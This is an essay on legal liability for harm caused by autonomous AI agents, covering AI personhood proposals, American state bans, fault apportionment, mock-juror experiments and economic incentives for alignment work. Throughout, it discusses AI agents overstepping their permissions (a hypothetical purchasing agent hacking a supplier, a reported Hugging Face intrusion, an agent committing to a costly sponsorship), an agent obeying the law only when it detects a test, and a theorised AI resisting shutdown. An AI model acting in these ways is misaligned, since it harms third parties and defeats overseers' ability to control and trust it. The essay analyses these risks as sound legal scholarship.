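Under Roman law, slaves could not own property, but a master could let a slave run a business with a fund called the *peculium*, which legally still belonged to the master. If the slave made a deal and didn't pay, the other party could sue the master for up to the value of the fund plus whatever the master had gained from the deal. This cap did not apply if the master had authorised the deal.

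The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital *peculium* for robots, but it would need some changes to help the supplier. In Roman law, the *peculium* capped a master's liability for a slave's contracts, while a victim of damage relied on noxal surrender. It would therefore have helped a supplier the purchasing agent failed to pay more than one whose computers the agent broke into. The master could also normally deduct what the slave owed him before outsiders were paid. Under that rule, if the purchasing agent's fund held $500,000 and the agent "owed" the firm $400,000, the supplier would get at most $100,000. A modern version should pay the firm last. Otherwise, the firm could empty the fund on paper by lending its agent money.

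The comparison with slavery is ugly. A slave was a human being and plainly a moral agent, but Roman law did not let him own the *peculium*, the money he managed. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) mentions slavery as the one historical case of duties without rights, and rejects it as a model for anything. The *peculium* is still useful evidence about how a capped fund works, because the cap protected the master's wealth regardless of anyone's view of the slave's mind.

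A company would give the supplier the defendant it needs, with a fund, a registered identity, directors to represent it and property that a court can seize. The firm could therefore create an AI defendant without new legislation by putting its purchasing agent into a separate company. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) cites Linda Halsey's argument that a ban on AI personhood conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates. The supplier could sue the separate company but might find that it has very little money, a long-standing problem with undercapitalised companies.

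### Electronic persons and the liability shield

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding, and it also listed other options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and registration numbers for robots. Together, these would give a victim most of what an electronic person could.

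More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, arguing that no existing kind of personhood fitted a robot. A robot treated as a natural person would acquire human rights, while companies and trusts both need human beings behind them. The experts also thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. That criticism looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The argument about existing kinds of personhood is still good, but a legislature can create a new kind. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

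The more serious objection is that companies would use electronic persons to avoid liability. Legal scholars who raise it cite the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that borrowed heavily to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that the council was a separate legal person and that its members were not liable for its debts. If the purchasing agent were liable instead of the firm and had a fund of $50,000, the supplier would recover 2.5% of its loss.

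Legal personhood for an AI agent is harmful if the agent replaces a human or corporate defendant, and mostly redundant if it is an additional one. If the supplier could sue the agent as well as the firm and the developer, it would lose nothing and might gain $50,000. But a legislature could get the supplier the same money by requiring the firm to buy insurance, without registering a new kind of person.

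In 1992, Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else. He answered the objection that an AI could not answer for its mistakes by saying that it could be insured. In a passage quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, he also reduced the question of legal personhood to whether an entity can and should be "the subject of a set of legal rights and duties". This makes personhood a practical choice, but it doesn't show that the choice would be a good one for the purchasing agent, whose insurance premiums somebody else would have to pay.

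Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), argue that AI agents neither need nor should have legal personhood, and that humans are responsible for what they do. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, was more open to the idea. Its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law* raised legal personality as a possible, if radical, response to cases where no human or company is liable, but did not propose any reforms. Strict liability would also cover those cases, and the defendant would be an existing person or company, usually with more money than an AI system.

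### Persons the law creates and persons it recognises

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and co-authors, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. For example, a legislature could let an AI agent make contracts and sanction it for breaking them, without deciding whether it is conscious or giving it the right to vote.

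Alexander and colleagues think that anyone who wants to give rights to AI must first choose between two kinds of personhood. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can change their rights or dissolve them. Natural persons, whom the law recognises rather than creates, have a legal identity that carries rights a state can't simply withdraw, including the right to life and freedom from slavery. According to the paper, a fictional person can't be upgraded into a natural one. The fictional person would be an organisation set up around the AI, not the AI itself, much as some countries have created legal persons to protect rivers.

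The paper concludes that treating current AI systems as objects works well enough. For some future systems that closely resemble humans, it tentatively recommends legal identity, because people may want to marry companion robots or leave them money, and neither is possible with an object. The argument is based on keeping the law coherent and doesn't assume that the robots would be sentient.

Legal identity would be a bad way to compensate the supplier, and treating the AI system as a fictional person would be enough. A court can dissolve a company and sell its assets, but it could hardly order the deletion of an agent with a right to life. The firm could also argue that it was no longer the agent's keeper, because nobody was allowed to own it. These drawbacks might be acceptable if an AI system deserved such rights, but that would need a separate argument about what the system is.

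Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would also give AI some of a company's rights, but to prevent violent conflict between humans and AI. They consider future systems that outperform people at most valuable work and pursue long-term goals of their own. A company would want to switch off or reprogram a system with the wrong goals, and the system would have reason to resist. In their model, a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Legal penalties would deter the AI very little, because it would already expect to be switched off.

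Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. Humans might then offer an AI computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Suppose that disabling humanity would be worth 50 to the AI once, while trade would be worth 10 a year. Ignoring any preference for early gains, peace is the better choice if the AI expects trade to last more than five years. The rights would also give the AI something to lose, which is why Salib and Goldstein regard them as a prerequisite for imposing duties on it.

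This theory requires an AI with goals and foresight, but not one that can deserve blame. It also requires humans to keep having something worth buying, which Salib and Goldstein argue could remain true even if AI became better at every task. A greater worry is that a system could use its property to prepare for the conflict that the rights were meant to prevent, and they accept that private rights would not rule out catastrophe. Their proposal would do little for the supplier now, because nobody has shown that a purchasing agent wants money for itself. Taking $50,000 from its fund would mainly affect the firm that had to refill it.

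### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents duties but no rights. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law treats some actions as its own and imposes duties on it. They think the law can reasonably do this once an entity can reason about its duties and change its behaviour accordingly. They write that we don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, we could reasonably require it to do so.

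The proposal's main aim is to have developers build agents that refuse to break the law, particularly in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. But it would also give vicarious liability the wrongdoer it lacks when the worker is software. If an agent had a duty to stay out of other people's computers and broke into one, it would have breached that duty. The firm could then be liable for the breach, as an employer is for an employee's, and the firm would still be the one to pay.

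Some duties depend on intention, and critics doubt that an AI can have intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may largely consist of a plan or disposition to pursue some end, which an AI could have without feeling anything. They also suggest attributing mental states to AIs in whichever way best protects society, regardless of whether AIs actually have them. That approach is reasonable for deciding when an agent must refuse a task, but less reasonable for convicting a company of deliberate hacking.

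*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites Spanish entities without legal personality as a precedent for treating AI agents as legal actors. Spanish tax law, for instance, can impose obligations on an estate that the heirs have not yet accepted. The proposal is weaker on the technical side, because an agent might obey the law whenever it detected a test and break it later. LASST's account of the agents that entered Hugging Face also suggests that an agent can recognise a rule and still disobey it.

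A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, shows that a legislature could help victims without giving the AI any duties. It would make certain developers strictly liable for some harms to third parties if a model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in an adult human. This looks better for the supplier than legal actorship because the bill specifies who would pay.

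### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states, starting with Idaho, have passed or considered laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. Liebman reports that the sponsor of Idaho's law, Tammy Nichols, warned fellow legislators about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

- Idaho's law, passed in 2022, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements".
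- North Dakota passed a law in 2023 that SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* counts as another ban. Liebman shows that it isn't one. The original bill would have denied personhood to AI and even to corporations, but the enacted version only gives a general definition of "person".
- Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, animals and much else. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an animal rights group, has challenged it in court. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).
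- Tennessee excluded AI, software and machines from the word "person" in its statutes in April 2026, as FastDemocracy records.
- Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).
- Missouri had two bills in 2026 to declare AI non-sentient. A House committee approved one by 9 votes to 0 in March, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. A Senate committee heard the other that month, as reported by Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*.
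- Ohio's bill, which would also declare AI non-sentient, was in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*.
- South Carolina and Washington had bills pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. Both copied a list of eleven kinds of nonperson from Utah, including the weather.

Sponsors have given various reasons. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The Tennessee House Republicans' press release on their state's bill, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentions robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and attempts to run AI systems for public office. The Regulatory Review reports a concern in Oklahoma that companies might blame their software for accidents, which is the reason most relevant to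 the supplier.

### Do the bans make anyone pay?

Human liability does not depend on these declarations. AI systems were not legal persons before Idaho acted, and Air Canada's separate-entity argument failed without any such statute. California banned the autonomy defence without mentioning personhood. Denying personhood to the agent doesn't make anyone else liable. If the firm and the developer were both careful, a negligence claim would fail in Tennessee, as it would have before April 2026. A ban on AI personhood would stop a judge from accepting an AI with no money as a substitute defendant, though there is little sign that judges want to.

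Missouri's Senate bill could help defendants because it would declare AI incapable of bearing fault or liability. The firm might cite that declaration to argue that its purchasing agent committed no wrong for which an employer could be liable. Utah's law could have a similar effect. The Nonhuman Rights Project reads it as preventing courts from recognising the "legal rights or duties" of the listed entities, which would stop judges from treating an AI agent as a legal actor. A legislature that passes such a ban should therefore also specify who pays for harm that AI agents cause.

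The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any attempt to hold an AI liable and assign responsibility for harm to "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not in itself excuse anyone from liability. The bill also declares AI non-sentient, but these clauses would help the supplier far more than that declaration, and would work just as well without it.

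The bill needs clearer drafting, however. Its definition of an owner includes anyone who creates an AI system, so a developer could count as an owner too. Another clause protects developers from paying for a user's misuse unless they were negligent or the design was defective. The bill also makes owners or users responsible for harm without mentioning carelessness, then says that poor supervision "may constitute negligence". If the first clause already imposes strict liability, the second is hardly needed. A court would have to decide whether a careful firm must pay, which is the question the supplier most needs answered.

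### Liability and AI welfare

Whether an AI system can suffer is a separate question from who pays for the harm it does. The law already separates the two for animals. Alexander and colleagues point out that animals are objects in law, but welfare statutes still protect them. A state could similarly deny personhood to AI systems and later forbid people to mistreat them, if there were evidence that they could be mistreated.

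A declaration of non-sentience makes that harder. Ohio's bill would declare AI systems non-sentient "for all purposes" under state law and say that none may be considered conscious. The Regulatory Review accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But it cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade, and it objects that none of the nine states' measures expires or provides for a scientific review. It overstates the problem when it claims that the measures settle the matter permanently, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes. Still, repeal takes votes and someone willing to work on it.

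The Regulatory Review also warns that the AI bills could discourage research. In 1996 Congress barred the federal Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence was still legal, but funding for it fell by 96 percent. The parallel is loose, because the AI bills don't touch research budgets. Still, a regulator might see little reason to investigate something the law had declared impossible.

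The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year expiry date, or a compulsory review if a scientific body finds that the evidence has materially changed. It cites Britain's standing committee on animal sentience as a model. The British statute lists the animals it covers but lets a minister add other invertebrates without a new Act. A legislature that wants humans to pay for harm caused by AI can more simply specify which humans pay and leave sentience out of the statute.

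## Dividing the bill between developer, deployer and user

If humans must pay for what an AI agent does, courts still have to decide how much each of them pays. Suppose the developer knew its model tended to work around obstacles, and the manufacturing firm gave its purchasing agent more network access than it needed. Both were careless, but the supplier suffered a single $2 million loss. Courts have rules for dividing such a loss, and the choice of rule matters most when one defendant has no money.

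### How courts split a loss

In most American states, the jury assigns a percentage of fault to everyone whose carelessness contributed to the harm, including the victim. Under comparative fault, the court then reduces the damages by the victim's percentage. If the supplier had ignored a security update and the jury assigned it 10% of the fault, it could recover at most $1.8 million of its $2 million loss. Many states also bar victims from recovering anything if their share reaches 50% or 51%. A few keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing.

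Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage of the award. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share can claim a contribution from the others. Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share exceeds a threshold.

An employer is liable for its employee's entire share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

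Suppose the jury in the purchasing case assigns 10% of the responsibility to the supplier, 30% to the developer, 55% to the firm and 5% to the employee who gave the agent its task. The firm is liable for its employee's share as well as its own, so it owes 60%, or $1.2 million, but it is insolvent.

| Rule | Developer pays | Supplier's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability only | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
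| Joint and several liability | $1,800,000 | $200,000 |
| Several liability, with the insolvent share reallocated | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $2,000,000 |

Reallocation divides the firm's $1.2 million share between the supplier and the developer one to three, in proportion to their fault. If the firm could pay, the supplier would recover $1.8 million under any of the first three rules.

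Joint and several liability is hard on the developer, which pays 90% of the loss for 30% of the fault and has a worthless contribution claim against the firm. But somebody has to bear the firm's share, and the developer, unlike the supplier, could choose whether to do business with the firm.

The companies can change how they split the bill through an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's liability. The supplier never signed that contract, so it can still sue either of them, and an indemnity doesn't help the developer if the firm that gave it is insolvent. Nguyen and colleagues think contracts will mostly settle the split between developers and deployers, because both are usually corporations that can negotiate. Two large companies can, but a small manufacturer generally has to accept a developer's standard terms. From January 2027, a Colorado law will divide liability between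 developers and deployers by their relative fault in discrimination cases over certain automated decisions.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

If a jury could assign 25% of the fault to the agent, under several liability nobody would owe the supplier that $500,000. An AI system is not a legal person, so it doesn't belong on the verdict form, but jurors may blame it anyway. Nguyen and colleagues tested experimentally where that blame goes.

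One study recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. After some training in what counts as legal fault, each participant judged two of four invented cases. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user of the AI and the company that had built and deployed it.

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan made fake recordings of an influencer begging for rescue, one of them with an AI tool. A scammer used one to extract a ransom from her husband, but nobody knew which.
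- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with kidney disease ignored an AI tool's advice to see a doctor. A friend, who had used the tool to get him a diet plan, also suggested fasting, which put him in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI tool. The company trained the tool on it, strangers extracted long passages, and the author lost a book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website. To free up space, it deleted the records of a shop that shared the server.

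Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They gave it a share in 40% of the leaked-manuscript verdicts and 37% of the data-loss verdicts, but in only 16% of the kidnapping verdicts and about 10% of the weight-loss verdicts. The size of the share varied widely. One participant gave the AI 2% for the leak, another gave it 65% for deleting the files, and two verdicts put all the fault on it.

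How much fault participants assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to how far they thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel (correlations of about 0.1). Jurors can evidently blame software without having a view on whether it is a moral agent.

The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three people had originally assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's entire 15% to the company. The second increased the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which reduced the company's share and cost the victim $15,000.

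In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or the user picked up some of its share. It was the victim alone in 23, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. But this count includes people like the second participant, who only kept the proportions the same. The victim or user received more than proportional scaling would have given them in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The lower figure is the better measure of unfairness, since using the higher one means assuming that the company ought to absorb the AI's whole share. Even the 27% may include some verdicts from people who just changed their minds, because no comparison group redid its verdicts with the AI still on the form.

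### Verdicts near a threshold

In the last phase, participants learned how their percentages would turn into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed. Two-thirds learned a rule with a threshold, such as the 50% bar for victims, and the rest learned only rules without one. A juror who wanted the victim to be paid could now make that happen by shifting a few percentage points of fault.

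Only ten of 258 verdicts under a threshold rule (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with three of 131 (2.3%) in the other group. Nine of the ten crossed in the victim's favour. After statistical adjustment, threshold rules made a victim-friendly result 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6 points. No single rule had a statistically significant effect.

None of the people who moved a share across a threshold mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole award. This person assumed, though nothing in the case suggested it, that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons for 49% as for 50%.

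Real juries may be more willing than the experiment's participants to adjust their division of fault to affect the outcome. Many of the experimental verdicts were too far from a threshold for a small change to matter, and participants had no lawyers suggesting which findings would help whom. Eli Best and John Donohue's earlier study of actual verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would bar recovery.

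Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already impose it for some kinds of pollution, though they otherwise prefer several liability. The proposal would help a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. It would also let a victim collect the full award from a company found 1% at fault, so it depends on jurors not assigning that 1% to a company that did nothing wrong. The experiment is only moderately reassuring. It estimated a shift of 0.6 points under this rule, but the margin of error reached 7.5 points, and nobody told participants whether the user had any money.

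### Who people think caused the harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story closer to that of the purchasing agent, in which a general-purpose AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user. British and American participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

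In the first of five experiments, 50 people read that the user only asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI chose on its own to do so by hacking. They rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who made which decisions.

| Version of the story | Causation: AI | Causation: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
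| User ordered the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User asked for money, AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The first row is misuse and the other two are misalignment. The results depended on who chose the hacking, and hardly changed if the AI also chose the goal.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a human to hack the bank and the human obeyed. Participants blamed the human more than the AI (about 87 to 57), apparently because they expect a person to refuse. When the AI was the one obeying, participants had blamed it much less than the user who gave the order.

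The fourth experiment added a developer that had either skipped security tests or seen the danger when it ran them and released the AI anyway. Participants rated the developer as about as much a cause as the AI when the AI chose hacking, and about as much a cause as the user when the user ordered it. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. Since the developer was careless in both versions, the experiment can't show how people would judge a careful one.

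In the last experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI chose hacking, the user's causation rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single system, although the user did the same thing in both versions. A lawyer for the manufacturing firm would therefore have good reason to describe its purchasing agent as a collection of parts, since this might make the firm seem less responsible for what the agent did.

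A participant could give everyone 80, so these ratings are not shares of fault. They also come from people with no legal training, which may be why AI blame was so much higher here than among the mock jurors. Carro and Lagnado think their results are evidence against the responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible. But Matthias's argument was about whether it is just to hold humans responsible, which a survey can't settle.

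### Keeping the AI off the verdict form

Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that jurors would assign a large share of fault to an agent that chose its own harmful means, so there is good reason to keep the agent off the verdict form where each defendant owes only its own share. Defendants in California have little basis for adding it, since the comparative fault that section 1714.46 preserves is that of a "person or entity". But removing the AI didn't reliably shift its share to the company behind it when mock jurors assigned blame. Including the developer on the form would probably help, because its presence drew blame away from the user.

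A legislature could instead leave the AI on the verdict form and have the judge add its share to a named company's, as the Pennsylvania court did with the employee's. The victim would then bear none of the AI's share. But if a jury gave the AI 65%, even a careful company would pay most of the loss, which is close to strict liability. The legislature would be more honest if it adopted strict liability openly. If it doesn't, a judge could tell jurors to assess each company's own design and supervision, and not to increase the victim's share merely because the AI can't pay. Nobody has yet tested whether such an instruction works.

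### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming this person protects the technology and the company that made it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing emergency.

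The employee who types one sentence to the purchasing agent is in this position. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave a user who had made an innocent request a blame rating of about 50 out of 100. In the Tesla case, the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, but his position was different because he had taken his eyes off the road.

Because the firm is liable for its employee's share, the employee will rarely have to pay the supplier, though the firm may still fire them. A person running an agent at home has no employer to pay their share. Approval requests that nobody has time to read make that person's position worse, because they create a record of the person agreeing to everything.

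### Following the arrows back

*Operational Agency* treats an agent's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence about the people behind it, and proposes a method for dividing fault among them. The court draws a graph with a point for each person, company and AI agent, and an arrow wherever one influenced another. Each arrow gets a label, such as "design choice" or "prompt", and a heavy, moderate or light weight. The weight depends on how far the action the arrow represents pushed the agent towards a harmful goal, how foreseeable the harm was and how careless the action was. AI agents appear on the graph but bear no liability, so the court follows the arrows back through them to humans and companies.

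In the paper's example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material. If the developer rewarded fast data collection above legality and ignored warnings in the logs, its arrow is heavy and the user's is light. If the user told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows are heavy. A company that fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further for a particular use, would get its own arrow. The paper also handles the crumple zone well, because if the design hides what the agents are doing, the user's ignorance counts against the developer.

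The weights are not percentages, though, so a jury would still have to decide whether heavy and light mean 70% and 30% or 95% and 5%. The paper also says that developers bear no fault for unforeseeable behaviour, but it treats them as knowing about any risk reflected in their training data. A frontier model's training data describes nearly every risk, so this exemption could protect developers very little.

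### Asking whose plan it was

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, starts from the harmful act and asks whose plan it belonged to. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains acting together in terms of plans that fit together. Yao doesn't claim that AI agents really share plans with people, only that a log can show where an agent left the task it was given. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

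1. Did a human give the agent an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's recorded subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Was it high-risk, for instance because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking?

If an agent's step connects to the goal it was given, the agent resembles an independent contractor that chose its own methods. The user is not automatically liable, but the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation. Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

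If nothing connects the agent's step to the user's goal, the agent has substituted a goal of its own, like an employee on a "frolic", who acts for their own purposes instead of the employer's. The user then owes nothing, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective product. The victim can therefore sue the developer, whereas ordinary employment law might leave them with nobody to sue.

### The purchasing agent under both methods

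Suppose the developer's tests had shown agents getting around access controls, the firm gave the agent unnecessary network access, and the employee made an ordinary request. On the Operational Agency graph, the developer's arrow would be heavy, the firm's moderate and the employee's light. Yao's questions give a similar result. The break-in was connected to the goal of getting the parts, but it was high-risk and the agent never asked. The employee is therefore not automatically liable, and the companies may be. However, Yao tends to group developers and deployers together and offers little help with dividing liability between them, which is what these two defendants would dispute.

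The methods give different results if the agent causes the $2 million loss by mining cryptocurrency on the supplier's servers. Suppose the developer had tested carefully and found no sign of such behaviour, while the firm had carelessly given the agent unlimited access. Under Operational Agency, the firm would be liable and the developer would not, provided that some misuse of that access was foreseeable. Under Yao's framework, the developer would owe the full $2 million, because the mining served no goal of the firm's.

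Neither result is quite right. Releasing the firm rewards its carelessness, and Yao accepts elsewhere that a user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault. But under Operational Agency, the supplier would recover nothing if the firm had been careful too. A court could avoid both problems by holding the developer strictly liable and letting it claim a contribution from the firm if the firm was careless. This would require a stricter rule than the usual American test for design defects.

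Yao's second question also relies on the agent's account of what it was doing. If the agent logged that it was mining cryptocurrency to pay for the parts, the mining would connect to the firm's goal and the developer would no longer be strictly liable. Yao would count missing or self-serving logs against whoever controlled the logging. Courts should be just as suspicious of a complete log in which the agent gives a convenient reason.

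## How each rule changes what a developer spends on alignment

When a court makes somebody pay for the supplier's $2 million loss, it also gives developers a reason to prevent the next break-in. The strength of that reason depends on which liability rule the court applies. Economists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with drivers and factories in mind, and their standard model is simple enough to apply to the purchasing agent.

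### The standard model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes someone whose activity might hurt others and who spends an amount x on precautions. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If an accident causes a loss L, the expected cost to society is

x + p(x)L

and the best level of spending is the one that makes this sum smallest.

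Aligning the purchasing agent means making it reliably do what its developer and user intend and stay within the limits they set. Suppose the developer can spend nothing, $50,000 or $150,000 on this (the figures are invented).

| Alignment spending | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | 4% | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| $150,000 | 2% | $40,000 | $190,000 |

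The first $50,000 prevents $120,000 of expected harm. The next $100,000 prevents only $40,000, so it isn't worth spending, even though a 4% chance of a break-in remains.

These calculations assume that the developer can pay any award in full, that victims always find out who harmed them, and that the spending benefits only one deployment. But one round of alignment training improves every copy of a model. If the same training served three deployments, the extra $100,000 would prevent $120,000 of expected harm and be worth spending. It is therefore worth spending much more on aligning a widely used model than the table shows, but the comparison between rules works the same way.

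### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, the developer pays for its alignment work and for every break-in. Its costs are the same as society's, so it spends $50,000. The employer's rule would have much the same effect on break-ins if courts treated the developer as the employer, because an employer's own care is no defence.

Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would treat spending $50,000 on alignment as reasonable care. A developer that spent that much would owe nothing if the agent broke in anyway. A developer that spent nothing would expect to pay $200,000 in damages, or $120,000 if courts counted only the break-ins that reasonable care would have prevented. Either way, spending $50,000 is cheaper. The economist John Prather Brown showed in 1973 that both rules lead to the right amount of care if courts set the standard correctly.

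The rules differ in who bears the remaining harm. Out of 100 deployments, about four suppliers will lose $2 million each. The developer pays them $8 million in total under strict liability and nothing under negligence. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Negligence is clearly inadequate as compensation, but it can still work as an incentive to take care.

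A negligence rule works less well if courts set the standard wrongly. If a court thought no alignment work was necessary, the developer would do none. Requiring too much is less harmful in this example. If the court demanded $150,000 of alignment work, the developer would rather spend $50,000 and pay the expected $80,000 in damages, which is what it would do under strict liability.

A more likely problem is that courts can't see all of the work. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror, which courts can't measure and so can't include in a standard of care. Suppose $20,000 of the developer's $50,000 pays for permission limits and approval steps, which an expert can inspect, and $30,000 pays for training whose effect outsiders can't measure. The visible measures alone reduce the chance of a break-in from 10% to 7%. Under a negligence rule, the developer would buy only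 those, and the total cost to society would be $160,000. Under strict liability, it would also buy the training, because spending that $30,000 saves it $60,000 in expected damages.

Comparisons with rival models would give courts some idea of how good the training was. But developers are still learning which training methods work, and a jury will find the quality of training harder to judge than whether somebody restricted an agent's network access.

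Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that only strict liability rewards developers for looking for new safety methods, because reasonable care requires only established ones. Suppose a $10,000 research project has a one in four chance of finding a free way to cut the risk from 4% to 1%. Success would save a strictly liable developer $60,000, so the project is worth $15,000 to it on average. A developer that already meets the negligence standard would save nothing, and courts might expect it to use the new method from then on. The argument is strong because, as Weil says, nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

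Negligence law could change to deal with part of this. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main rule for developers but proposes a "malfunction doctrine". Under this doctrine, if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The purchasing agent's break-in would qualify. The developer would then have a reason to do good alignment work and to be able to explain that work. But if juries nearly always found against developers, the rule would in practice be strict liability.

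### Is it cheaper not to test?

So far the developer has known how risky its agent is. Suppose instead that half of all new models have a tendency to break into systems and half don't. A model with the tendency breaks in 20% of the time without alignment work and 8% of the time with $50,000 of it, so the averages across all new models are the same as before. The developer can run a test to find out which kind it has.

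Under strict liability, a developer that doesn't test its models spends $50,000 on alignment for each one and expects total costs of $130,000 per model. A developer that tests can skip the alignment work on harmless models. For each of the others, alignment work and expected damages come to $210,000. The average across all models is $105,000, so the test is worth up to $25,000 per model.

Under the known-trait rule for horses and dogs, a developer that doesn't test owes nothing and has no reason to spend anything on alignment. If it tests, it has an even chance of discovering the tendency and then facing the $210,000, so testing now leaves it $105,000 worse off on average, before the cost of the test itself. If it doesn't test, society bears $200,000 of expected harm. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, this problem mainly concerns tendencies that nobody has seen yet, which are the ones that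 most need testing.

Chemical manufacturers have faced a similar choice. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed liability law. Victims had to produce scientific evidence that a chemical caused their illness. A manufacturer that did no research could generally avoid liability, because nobody else was likely to do the research either. Doing the research might produce evidence against the manufacturer, and even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably protect it from suits.

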